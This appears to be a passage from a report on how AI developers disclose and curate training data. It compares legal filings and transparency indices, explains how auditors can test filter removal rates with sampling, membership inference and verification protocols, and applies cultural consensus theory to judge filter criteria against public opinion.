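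In August, most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, and none named the specific websites they had crawled, although the template calls for them. Without this information, the imaginary patient cannot find out whether her forum was a candidate for the training data, let alone whether a filter removed her post.

The yes-or-no questions are sometimes more informative. Maynard found that every provider said it used public datasets, so readers learn little from that answer. But OpenAI and Meta said they trained on data from users of their products, while the makers of Apertus, Bielik (a Polish model) and SmolLM3 said they did not. That difference could help someone decide where to type a private question about their health.

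### Open projects

Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public research initiative, is the best-known open project to complete the template. In the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its developers report 17 trillion tokens of text data for version 1.5, where the template would have accepted "more than 10 trillion". They also give the name and licence of each large dataset.

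The developers also give reasons for some value choices. They say they wanted to respect website owners' consent, so they removed the pages of sites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from crawls dating back to 2013. They let the amount of text in each language follow its natural frequency on the web, which they say improves the representation of communities whose languages most leading models lack. An opponent could reply that this still leaves speakers of small languages with very little text, but the developers have at least stated a position that outsiders can dispute.

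They filtered toxic text with a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and trained on Toxic Commons. That dataset is public, so an outsider could inspect the examples to see what the classifier learned to treat as toxic. The filing doesn't give the threshold or the removal rate, so the patients' group could not tell how many medical pages the filter removed. Readers have to look for such details in a technical report and in published code, but in July the code for preparing version 1.5's text was still "soon to come".

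Even this filing is incomplete. The copy that AI Accountability Lab archived has "yes" answers to the questions on whether the developers used crawlers and synthetic data, but it doesn't name any crawler or any model that generated the data.

Hugging Face published the summary for SmolLM3, a small model, as an interactive web page that was hard to save, so Maynard had to extract the completed template from the page's source code. The company had also adapted SmolLM3 from an earlier model whose data the summary doesn't describe. This is a serious gap for anyone tracing filters inherited from that model.

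The Olmo 3 research paper, data and code give the fullest account of filtering, and outsiders could use them to rerun the filters on the patient's post. No Olmo model appears on any of AI Accountability Lab's lists, so a reader who looks only for legal filings would miss this account.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Some companies that disclose little about their data write at length about their values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec explain how each company wants its models to behave and why. Johnston contrasts Anthropic's vague account of its data with its informative descriptions of model behaviour.

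These documents influence some training data. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then judges which of two answers follows them better. The principles are therefore used to curate data the model generates. OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024 partly as guidance for the researchers and raters who create post-training data.

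Neither document sets rules for choosing web pages. The patient can learn from them how the companies want a chatbot to talk to her about surgery, but not whether the companies' filters kept her own account of it. The documents also don't report how many training examples the principles changed, or how often human raters disagreed with the result. A company could sincerely want its model to discuss illness frankly and still use a word list that removes patients' frank descriptions.

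The table applies the grading scale to one filter or rule from each statement.

| Statement | What a reader learns | Criterion | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, California | It processes data to improve performance and accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic, EU filing for Claude Opus 5 | It filters, scores and blocks illegal content | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swiss National AI Institute, EU filing for Apertus v1.5 | Which toxicity classifier it used and what data trained it | 2 | 0 | 1 |
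| Olmo 3 paper, data and code | How the quality classifier works, how many documents each stage leaves and which tests guided the mix | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | Which principles guide post-training examples, and why | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No statement in the table scores 3 for effect or reason. The Olmo 3 paper comes closest, but it does not report removal rates by dialect or any objections from staff.

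### What the existing grades measure

Two research groups already grade transparency on a larger scale. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by researchers from the AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla, turns the EU template into 242 checks. Each check covers one piece of information, which scores 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. More important checks carry more weight.

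The framework has six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a "transparency" score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a "usefulness" score, which reflects whether people could act on the information. The researchers average the scores across eight sections and convert them into grades from A+ to F. They count optional fields, which rewards providers who go beyond the minimum, and ignore fields that do not apply.

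They first graded the four summaries available in January 2026 and a similar document from Microsoft.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Main reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) | Every field completed, with a few irrelevant details |
| Bria 3.2 | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) | Only licensed data, which requires little disclosure |
| Bielik | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) | Some datasets named only in other documents |
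| SmolLM3 | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) | One missing field and a page that is hard to save |
| Phi-4 | 33% (D) | 25% (F) | Whole sections missing |

Apertus came first largely because its developers followed the template closely and marked the sections that did not apply. Microsoft had not labelled its Phi-4 document as the legal summary, so the researchers weren't sure the company meant it as one. The document left out the part on user data. When asked about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information, which does not answer the question.

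The framework is useful for finding missing information, but it has two weaknesses for judging curation. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. Two people scoring separately would have better shown how much the grades depend on the grader. More seriously, the template barely covers quality filtering. Only 17 of the 242 checks concern data processing, and most of those cover opt-outs and illegal content.

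The scores in AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, which covers 64 summaries, show the consequence.

| Filing | Overall transparency | Overall usefulness | Data processing: transparency | Data processing: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus v1.5 | 86 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolLM3 | 81 | 85 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66 | 47 | 90 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60 | 53 | 90 | 67 |
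| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 57 | 48 | 90 | 57 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 57 | 51 | 76 | 35 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 53 | 48 | 66 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 43 | 41 | 100 | 57 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 32 | 24 | 52 | 0 |

Anthropic's filing scores 90% for transparency about data processing with one general sentence on removing content. For someone comparing developers' values, a high score in this column is therefore evidence only that the developer completed the form. The overall grades are more informative about sources. All six A or A+ grades for transparency went to European developers, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI received C or C+.

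*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired its data, including its main sources and the instructions it gave to the people who wrote data for it. Five cover properties such as size and languages. The other three cover the methods the company used to process the data, the purpose of each method, and how the company implemented it.

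Those three processing indicators go further than the EU template, and a full answer would reveal most of a filter's criterion. But they do not cover what share of each group's text the filter removed, which alternatives the company rejected or who objected. A company could therefore get a perfect score and still leave out much of what the patients' group wants to know.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 37 of 2023. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and Mistral's fell 37. These falls partly reflect new indicators, so they do not prove that each company became that much more secretive. But Wan and colleagues found some cases of a company no longer disclosing information it had published before.

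A company can satisfy a single indicator with little detail. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same project, Anthropic earns the point for data acquisition methods with a paragraph that lists broad categories, such as public web pages, data from third parties and data from users who opted in. The index scores separately whether companies disclose which behaviours they permit or prohibit in their models. A company can therefore earn credit for publishing its values without explaining how they affected its choice of data.

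The two projects can rank the same company very differently. IBM and Writer are among the index's three highest scorers, but AI Accountability Lab thinks six of their models need an EU summary and could not find one for any of them. IBM may have answered the index's questions in full without completing the European form. A buyer or journalist should check which questions a transparency score covers before relying on it.

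### Why the statements are short

Developers themselves have explained little. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the EU requirements, and Mistral did not reply. xAI has been more direct. In its lawsuit against California, it relies on the trade secret claim. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) also notes that the first Californian statements leave out details that companies consider competitively sensitive.

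In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) presume that companies were exploiting the year when the EU duty applied but the European Commission could not enforce it. The surge of filings around August 2026 fits this explanation.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) suggests that companies may not want to admit that they all train on roughly the same public data. This is conjecture, and nobody can test it without lists of domain names. If it is right, much of the difference between rival datasets must come from filtering, weighting and private data. Companies would then have a stronger commercial reason to keep secret the filters that contain many of the value choices outsiders want to examine.

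Early statements may also set the standard for later ones. According to Goodwin, many developers seem to have waited for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their Californian statements and will probably base their own on them. A small company that copies OpenAI's sentence about "a variety of techniques" might think it has followed good practice. It would do better to copy the Apertus entry on toxic text and add the threshold and the removal rate.

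## Checking whether a statement is true

When a developer publishes a removal rate, outsiders have a number to test, but how well they can test it depends on what the developer lets them see. Even a reviewer who can read all the training data may be unable to check the rate, because that data no longer includes the removed documents.

### What each level of access can confirm

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer provides. Level 1 is documentation of the dataset (1a) and of the people and companies that supplied it (1b). Level 2 is access to the data. The developer can answer yes-or-no questions about particular documents (2a), share part of the data (2b) or share all of it (2c). The table applies these levels to claims about curation.

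| Level | What the reviewer can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b: documentation | Whether the figures agree with each other and with other publications | Whether the developer ran the filter it describes |
| 2a: membership queries | Whether known documents survived the whole pipeline | Which step removed a missing document, and whether the answers are honest |
| 2b: a sample | The mix of languages, topics and sources in the kept data, if the sample is large and random | Rare material, and everything the filters removed |
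| 2c: the full data | The exact make-up of the kept data | Everything the filters removed |

Shen and colleagues also match each policy goal to the least disclosure that could serve it. Documentation is enough to show what a developer did to improve quality, and a regulator could verify it by inspecting the processing code. Judging whether the data represents a population takes a large random sample or the full dataset, and the disclosure laws require neither. Some claims are hard to verify from the data. For example, training text doesn't show whether annotators received the pay the developer reports, so Shen and colleagues expect false claims of this kind to surface mainly through complaints from workers and suppliers.

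Even with only the documentation, outsiders can check some of the arithmetic. In the Olmo 3 paper, Ettinger and colleagues report that length filters removed 103.4 billion of 252.6 billion documents, or 40.42% of the pool. Dividing the two counts gives 40.9%. Most of the percentages in that table fit a pool of about 256 billion, so the team may have used a slightly different total. This discrepancy is harmless, but the same quick check could reveal a serious one.

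Membership queries are useful for testing filters. Suppose a reviewer picks 400 pages in a dialect that she knows are in Common Crawl, and asks the developer whether each is in the training data. The share of "no" answers estimates how much of that dialect the whole pipeline removed, without her having to see the removed data. She would not learn whether a page was removed as a duplicate or because of its language. She would also have to trust the answers, which only someone with access to the data can verify.

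It is also unclear what counts as being "in" the data. If a model rewrote the imaginary patient's forum post as a question and answer, a search for her exact words would find nothing. Shen and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this weakness to use a text while evading inspection.

### Rerunning a published filter

Outsiders can run a filter if it is public and its input came from the public web. Stranisci and Hardmeier did this with five samples of about 103,000 English pages each. The number of people mentioned from each group barely varied between samples, which suggests that a reviewer can estimate a filter's overall effect without processing billions of pages.

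Few developers make this possible. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most models come without the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming any. Reviewers can rebuild a filter from its description, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did with GPT-3's quality classifier, but a rebuilt filter provides weaker evidence than the original. If it removes 12% of a group's texts where the developer claims 8%, the gap may come from differences between the two filters.

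A reviewer must also run the steps in the developer's order. *FineWeb2* reports that FineWeb's English filter removed about 60% of the pool. The Olmo 3 team used the same threshold but removed only 2.4%, probably because it ran the filter after the length and symbol filters, which had already removed many pages in other languages. Both figures can be true, but comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that one filter was 25 times as strict as the other.

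Auditors make mistakes too. Stranisci and Hardmeier say in their text that 93.5% of harmful sentences survived a Wikipedia-based quality filter, but their table gives 90.5%. Auditors, like developers, should therefore publish the code and counts behind their findings.

### Inspecting code and logs

With access to the pipeline code, a reviewer can confirm the threshold, the word list and the order of the steps, and can run test documents through it. She still has to check that this code produced the actual dataset. Hugging Face (2024) records in the FineWeb change log that it reprocessed 11 crawls on 31 May 2024, less than six weeks after the first release, because it had found a bug in how it removed duplicates from them. Until then, an accurate description of the intended method would have misdescribed part of the data. Rerunning the code on a small part of the input and comparing the result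 with the published output would catch some such errors.

Logs help check claims about quantity. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a very small language model, reports that one preparation stage examined 9,653,444 records and kept 2,961,947 (31%), and it lists the main reasons for rejection. It also notes that these counts do not measure how much each filter helped the model, because the developers trained no comparison model without it. A log can confirm how many pages a filter removed, but a claim that the filter "improved reliability" needs an experiment to support it.

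### Keeping the removed documents

A reviewer can sample the kept documents to see what harmful or worthless text got through the filter. The reviewer also needs the removed documents to see what was lost and to calculate a removal rate.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), on a model for cybersecurity, shows why developers themselves benefit from checking their filters. The developers had a language model label 1,000 random documents from their unfiltered data for quality and relevance, then compared the labels with the filters' decisions. The filters had rejected pages from two standard references, a catalogue of software vulnerabilities and one of attackers' methods, so the developers dropped most of their rule-based filters. The exact error rates are uncertain because the labels came from a model, but anyone in the field could see that those pages belonged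 in the data.

Often nobody can repeat such a check later. The datasheet for Salamandra, a family of open multilingual models, states that the developers left out documents with quality scores below 0.8. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) also states, "The original raw data was not kept." To read the documents that just missed the cutoff, an outsider would have to collect the sources again and rerun the filter. That may work for an archived web crawl, but it will often fail for pages from a developer's own crawler, since websites change and disappear.

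Some developers do better by publishing text they removed. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page, for example, includes a folder of removed documents for a language with the code "acd" alongside the dataset. This practice suits a public web collection better than one with licensed or private material, which the developer may have good reason to show only to an auditor.

Keeping a random sample of the documents collected costs far less than keeping them all. If the Olmo team had set aside one in every 100,000 documents before filtering and recorded what happened to each, it would have had a sample of about 2.5 million. If 0.18% of these were in African American Language, the share that Deas and colleagues found in a lightly filtered collection, the sample would contain about 4,500 such documents, enough for a serious audit even if software had mislabelled most of them. The developer must draw the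 sample before the first filter runs, because a later sample would miss whatever the earlier steps removed. The sample would also contain the personal data that the filters were meant to remove, so the developer should store it securely and set a date for deleting it.

### A worked audit

Suppose a transparency statement claims that a toxicity filter removes at most 5% of documents in a certain dialect. An auditor randomly samples 400 documents in that dialect from the text that entered the filter and finds that the filter removed 32 of them, or 8%.

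A different 400 documents would have given a somewhat different result, so the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such samples. The simple formula takes the observed share *p* and the sample size *n*:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here the square root of 0.08 × 0.92/400 is 0.0136. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.027, so the interval runs from 5.3% to 10.7%. The whole interval lies above 5%, so the auditor can report that the evidence contradicts the claim. If the true rate were 5%, fewer than one in a hundred samples of 400 would include 32 or more removed documents.

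If the auditor had checked only 50 documents and found 4 removed, again 8%, the square root would grow to 0.038 and the interval would run from 0.5% to 15.5%. That interval includes 5%, so the claim may well be true. If the filter removed exactly 5% of documents, about a quarter of such audits would still find 4 or more removed.

The simple formula is unreliable for counts as small as four. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is more reliable for such small counts and leads to the same conclusions.

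| Documents drawn | Removed | Simple interval | Wilson interval | Verdict on "at most 5%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 32 (8%) | 5.3% to 10.7% | 5.7% to 11.1% | Contradicted |
| 50 | 4 (8%) | 0.5% to 15.5% | 3.2% to 18.8% | Undecided |

The audit should count as confirming the claim only if the whole interval lies below 5%. With 400 documents and the Wilson method, that requires the filter to have removed 11 or fewer. A count of 29 or more contradicts the claim, and a count from 12 to 28 is inconclusive. The auditor should publish these cut-offs before drawing the sample, so that neither side can dispute them afterwards.

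A check can reach the wrong conclusion if texts are labeled incorrectly. Deas and colleagues used software to identify dialect texts in C4, and native speakers checked its labels. They confirmed 45% of the texts that the software gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but only 23% of those it gave a probability of over 90%. Raising the threshold therefore made the selection less accurate, perhaps because the software gives lists of artists' names higher probabilities than ordinary writing.

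Suppose only 180 of the auditor's 400 documents were in the dialect and the other 220 were mostly spam. If the filter removed 26 of the 220 and 6 of the 180, its rate for the dialect would be 3.3%, and the audit would no longer contradict the claim. If the mislabelled documents were instead ones the filter tends to keep, the true rate could be well above 8%. The auditor should therefore ask native speakers to confirm the dialect of each text before anyone looks at the filter's decisions. Deas and colleagues' three readers agreed substantially on this question, so this is workable. At a confirmation rate of 45%, the auditor would need about 900 candidates to get 400 confirmed documents.

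This problem also weakens a published comparison of 16 filters. Deas and colleagues used the same software to select its web texts, choosing those rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. If the labels were as poor there as in C4, part of the disadvantage they found for African American Language comes from texts that were lists or imitations.

The arithmetic also assumes that the 400 documents are independent. If 200 came from one forum, a single rule about that site could determine half the result, and the true uncertainty would be greater than the formula gives. The auditor should limit the number of documents from each website. She should also draw the sample herself so that the developer cannot choose favourable documents.

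### Looking for traces in the model

A reviewer with no access to the training data can try membership inference, which looks for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on a particular text. Most methods rely on a model's tendency to predict text it was trained on slightly better than other, similar text.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. It scored each method by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The two best methods averaged 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest tested, compares how well the model predicts a text with how much a compression program can shrink it.

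In a part of the test particularly relevant to curation, Shi and colleagues compared web pages that scored just above the quality filter's threshold, which OLMo 2 learned from, with pages just below it, which the filter had rejected. The more effective methods averaged 0.62. If the patient used one of them to check whether her post had passed the filter, the answer would be only somewhat more reliable than a coin toss.

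The tests worked far better on mathematics exercises written to train or test models, where the effective methods averaged 0.86. A reviewer could therefore use the tests to question a developer's claim to have excluded a known set of exercises.

Earlier studies often reported better results because their training texts and comparison texts differed in other ways. If the training texts date from 2016 and the comparison texts from 2024, a method may only be detecting the date. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups for quality, date and wording wherever they could. When they dropped the matching, AUC rose or fell by up to 0.42. A reviewer who compares old forum posts with new ones could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

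Stronger methods require a lot of computation. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) describes the best ones as requiring many reference models, trained to show the reviewer how a text changes a model's predictions. The paper applies these methods to models of up to one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It describes methods that need less computation as brittle, with success that is close to arbitrary.

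Researchers disagree about whether post-training data is easier to detect. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of privacy risks, describes membership inference as much more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. Shi and colleagues found little difference between training stages once they excluded the mathematics exercises, and the detection methods did no better than chance on one set of preference data. Fine-tuning on a small private dataset probably leaves clearer traces than the large, general post-training that OLMo 2 received.

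Testing many documents together can combine weak signals, so the owner of a forum with 100,000 posts has a better chance than one patient of finding out whether a model was trained on their data. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such tests have needed texts known to be in the training data, texts known to be outside it, and a further set for calibration. An outsider rarely has all of these without the developer's help.

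Website owners can also add a canary, a unique made-up phrase, to a page and later test whether a model recognises it. An owner could in principle test a filter by planting different canaries in pages that otherwise differ only in dialect. If a model recognised only the canary from the page in the mainstream dialect, the owner would have grounds to suspect the filter. If it recognised neither, the owner would learn almost nothing, because the crawler may have missed the pages or the model may not have memorised the canaries.

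### Proof that a stated dataset was the one used

Membership tests can suggest that a model was trained on a text, but they cannot show that it was trained on nothing else. To show that, the developer has to keep evidence during training.

The simplest version is a training log. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is close enough to the next saved copy. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if a developer could forge a second log that also passed this check, the model would appear both to have been trained on certain texts and not to have been trained on them.

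Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a protocol that makes training logs harder to forge. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use. The verifier also checks how well the model predicts given data. Models predict data unusually well just after training on it, so this helps show whether the developer used an item at the stated time. They report catching every attack then known against such logs.

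*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that a developer could train first on a private dataset and start the log afterwards, so the verifier must also check the starting point. Checking every interval would amount to training the model again, and developers may be unwilling to hand over saved copies of a commercial model. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Choi and colleagues' protocol does not work when the data isn't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from feedback on its own answers. Many recent models go through this stage. Proving that a developer did *not* use a certain dataset remains an open problem.

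Cryptography might let a developer prove a claim without showing anyone the data or the model. In a system called ZkAudit, the developer first publishes commitments to its dataset and model, which work like sealed fingerprints, and a proof that the model was trained on that dataset. An auditor can then request the result of a calculation on the sealed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says research on proofs of training is only beginning to produce prototypes, and one of its examples is for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning, which takes much less computing than pretraining. It also cites protocols that certify statistical properties of a dataset without revealing any examples.

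A patients' group could one day use such a protocol to confirm a removal rate, but only if the developer had committed to the unfiltered text and the filter's code before running the filter, as well as to the final training data. The final data alone shows only what the developer kept. Until these methods work for large models, publishing fingerprints of the input, code and output files is an easy partial substitute. It doesn't prove that the developer trained on those files, but it lets a later auditor confirm that nobody has altered the files since the fingerprints were published.

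### From true data to the model's behaviour

Suppose an auditor confirms that a filter removed 8% of texts in one dialect and 2% in another. The model might still serve speakers of both equally well, because the developer can give the first dialect more weight during training or add conversations in that dialect during post-training. Shen and colleagues note that no transparency requirement covers weighting done through the training algorithm.

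Post-training can also introduce an imbalance that the pretraining data did not have. A developer could balance its pretraining data carefully and then use a reward model that gives lower scores to answers in a dialect, as Mire and colleagues found some reward models do. A true statement about the pretraining filters would not reveal this. Pretraining data still matters, since Tice and colleagues found that post-training weakened the effects of text about AI without removing them. How much of an imbalance survives post-training has to be measured for each model.

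Model tests measure the answers users receive. To compare two dialects, a reviewer could write 200 health questions, have native speakers translate each into both, and ask doctors to grade the answers without knowing which dialect was used. The questions should be new, because a model may have learned the answers to published ones. To test the effect of patients' accounts missing from the training data, she could ask the model about the practical side of recovering from surgery, which forums cover in more detail than textbooks, and compare its answers with what former patients report.

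Such a test needs no access to the data, but it can't identify the cause of a difference. Poor answers in one dialect might come from the filter, the source weights, the raters or a later safety rule. If a developer releases copies of the model from different stages of training, a reviewer can see when the gap appears. The best evidence about a filter comes from training one model on the filtered data and another on the same data without the filter, but developers can usually afford this only for small models.

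A false statement still matters when the scores are equal, because the 200 questions cover only a small part of what people ask. For example, a filter that removed accounts of a rare illness might not measurably harm answers about common ones. The auditor should therefore report the removal rate and the test results separately, and say which groups and subjects the test left out.

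## Testing the values against public opinion and official standards

After an auditor confirms what a filter removed, a reviewer still needs a standard for judging whether that material should have been removed. Public opinion and official lists of harmful content are the easiest standards to express in numbers.

A criterion has to be concrete before anyone can compare it with public opinion. Few people have a view on a threshold of 0.65, and asking about "low-quality text" reveals little because almost everyone is against it. A reviewer can instead show people pages from just above and just below the threshold, ask whether each one belongs in the training data, and compare their answers with which pages the filter kept. Before making that comparison, the reviewer needs to check whether those people share a view.

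### How cultural consensus theory works

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask townspeople which diseases are contagious, because they know neither the accepted answers in that culture nor which informants know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among informants. Tennis players, for example, agree about tennis more than non-players do, so a person who often agrees with the others probably knows the subject. The method, called cultural consensus theory, has six steps and measures cultural consensus, which is agreement within a defined population on how a question should be answered.

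1. The researcher puts the same questions to every respondent separately.
2. For each pair of respondents, she calculates *M*, the share of questions on which their answers match.
3. She corrects *M* for lucky guesses. The model assumes that respondent *i* knows the answer with probability *D<sub>i</sub>*, called competence, and otherwise guesses among *L* options. Two respondents then match with probability *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>*)/*L*, so (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1) estimates *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>*. With two options this is 2*M* − 1, which gives 0 to a pair who match half the time and 1 to a pair who always match.
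4. She enters the corrected figures in a matrix with a row and a column for each respondent. Factor analysis then looks for one set of competence scores whose products reproduce the matrix. It gives each factor an eigenvalue, a number that shows how much of the pattern the factor explains.
5. She tests the fit. If everybody draws on the same set of answers, the first factor explains several times as much as the second, and nobody has a negative score. Researchers usually ask for a ratio above three to one.
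6. If the data pass, she estimates the shared answers, giving more weight to more competent respondents. For example, if someone with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and someone with 0.2 says "false", the probability of "true" is 86%.

Romney and colleagues first tried this on a general knowledge quiz, where they knew the answers. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions. The first eigenvalue was five times the second, the estimated competence scores correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers.

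They then applied it to interviews from a Guatemalan town, where 24 residents had sorted 27 diseases. When the question was which diseases are contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. When it was which diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people who answered had negative scores. The other 12 did not share a set of answers either. A population can therefore agree on one question about a subject and not on another, so a developer who finds agreement about hate speech cannot assume there is agreement about obscenity.

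The theory assumes that respondents answer independently, that the questions are about equally hard, and that one set of answers applies to everyone. Romney and colleagues designed it for shared beliefs and wrote that "preference" data need other models. Whether a page belongs in a training set is partly a matter of preference. The method can still detect a shared norm, and Romney and colleagues cite a study of consensus on acceptable ways to discipline children. But on questions of value, a high competence score shows only that a person's answers are close to the group's usual answers.

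### An invented panel

Suppose a reviewer shows 40 documents, including the woman's forum post about her breast surgery, to panels of three former patients and three parents of schoolchildren. Each person answers "keep" or "remove" for each document. Each disagrees with the rest of their group on two documents, and no two people do so on the same document. The two groups' majority answers also differ on 4 documents in panel A and on 12 in panel B.

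| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that divide the groups | 4 | 12 |
| Matches between two people in the same group | 36 of 40 (corrected: 0.8) | 36 of 40 (corrected: 0.8) |
| Matches between people in different groups | 32 of 40 (corrected: 0.6) | 24 of 40 (corrected: 0.2) |
| First eigenvalue | 3 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 4.2 | 3 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 3.0 |
| Second eigenvalue | 3 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6 | 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 |
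| Ratio | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Three-to-one rule | Passes | Fails |

These calculations use 0.8 for the diagonal of the matrix, where each respondent is compared with herself. Romney and colleagues' procedure estimates the diagonal instead, which gives ratios of 8.5 and 1.8 and leads to the same conclusions.

Panel A's shared answer gives the reviewer a standard to compare the filter with. If the panel would keep 25 of the documents and the filter removed 10 of those, the criterion conflicts with the panel's view on those 10, and she can read them to find out why. Panel B has no single view to compare the filter with, so she should report the two groups separately.

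A panel can pass the test even if its groups disagree completely on one subject. If the groups had divided on seven documents, the ratio would be 3.6, just enough to pass. All seven could be patients' accounts of illness, the subject that matters most to the patients.

The ratio can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each say "keep" to a random 90% of pages will match on 82%, which the correction turns into 0.64. A panel that answered this way would tend to pass without reading anything. Romney and colleagues point out that measuring agreement by covariance avoids this bias. The reviewer can also choose documents near the threshold, where she expects both answers to be common.

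Later researchers have offered other tests. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, judge the fit by proportional reduction in error, which is roughly how much knowing the shared answers improves predictions of people's answers. For groups like panel B, *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that allows several sets of shared answers, and *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) applies the same idea to public opinion about AI.

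### How much people agree about text

Studies of toxicity are the most relevant evidence, because their raters judged the kind of text that filters judge. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people in the United States rate social media comments. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A classifier trained on the average rating would therefore keep some text that the people most exposed to abuse would remove.

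Toxicity ratings also vary with the rater's politics. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people to rate a small set of posts and answer questions about their beliefs. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A developer that recruits raters without asking about their views can't tell how much its toxicity filter depends on who signed up.

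People agree more about facts than about morals. For *Global MMLU* (2024), which revises a widely used exam for language models, at least three people judged whether each sampled question depended on cultural knowledge and whether it would go out of date. They agreed completely about what would go out of date in 12 school and university subjects, but disagreed on both judgments for questions that describe moral scenarios. The raters were classifying data, as a curator does, but they were not deciding whether to delete it.

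Cross-national studies mostly concern model answers. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the rater, so researchers can check whether preferences differ by country. Developers could use the ratings to choose post-training examples, but the participants did not judge web pages.

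GlobalOpinionQA is a set of questions from international surveys, used to compare models' answers with those of people in different countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that the model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. They admitted that it was "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinion". *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) quotes this remark and uses cultural consensus theory to address the problem.

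They took answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, for ten countries and twelve subjects. They then had ten language models answer as a typical person from each country. On corruption, the models' shared answers matched the human ones on more than 80% of questions on average. On science and technology, the match fell to between 36% and 48%. On both subjects, the models agreed among themselves more than people did. Some of the survey's questions suit the theory badly. For example, the well-being questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, and differences in those answers reflect income rather than values.

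These results suggest that developers who simulate the public to save money risk overstating how much people agree. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes panels of four simulated people for each of 20 countries. Every panel passed the three-to-one rule, with median ratios of 22 and 23 for the two models tested. By comparison, Guatemalan residents who agreed strongly about contagion had a ratio of about 9. A developer that consulted such a panel about its filter could report near-unanimous public support without asking any real people.

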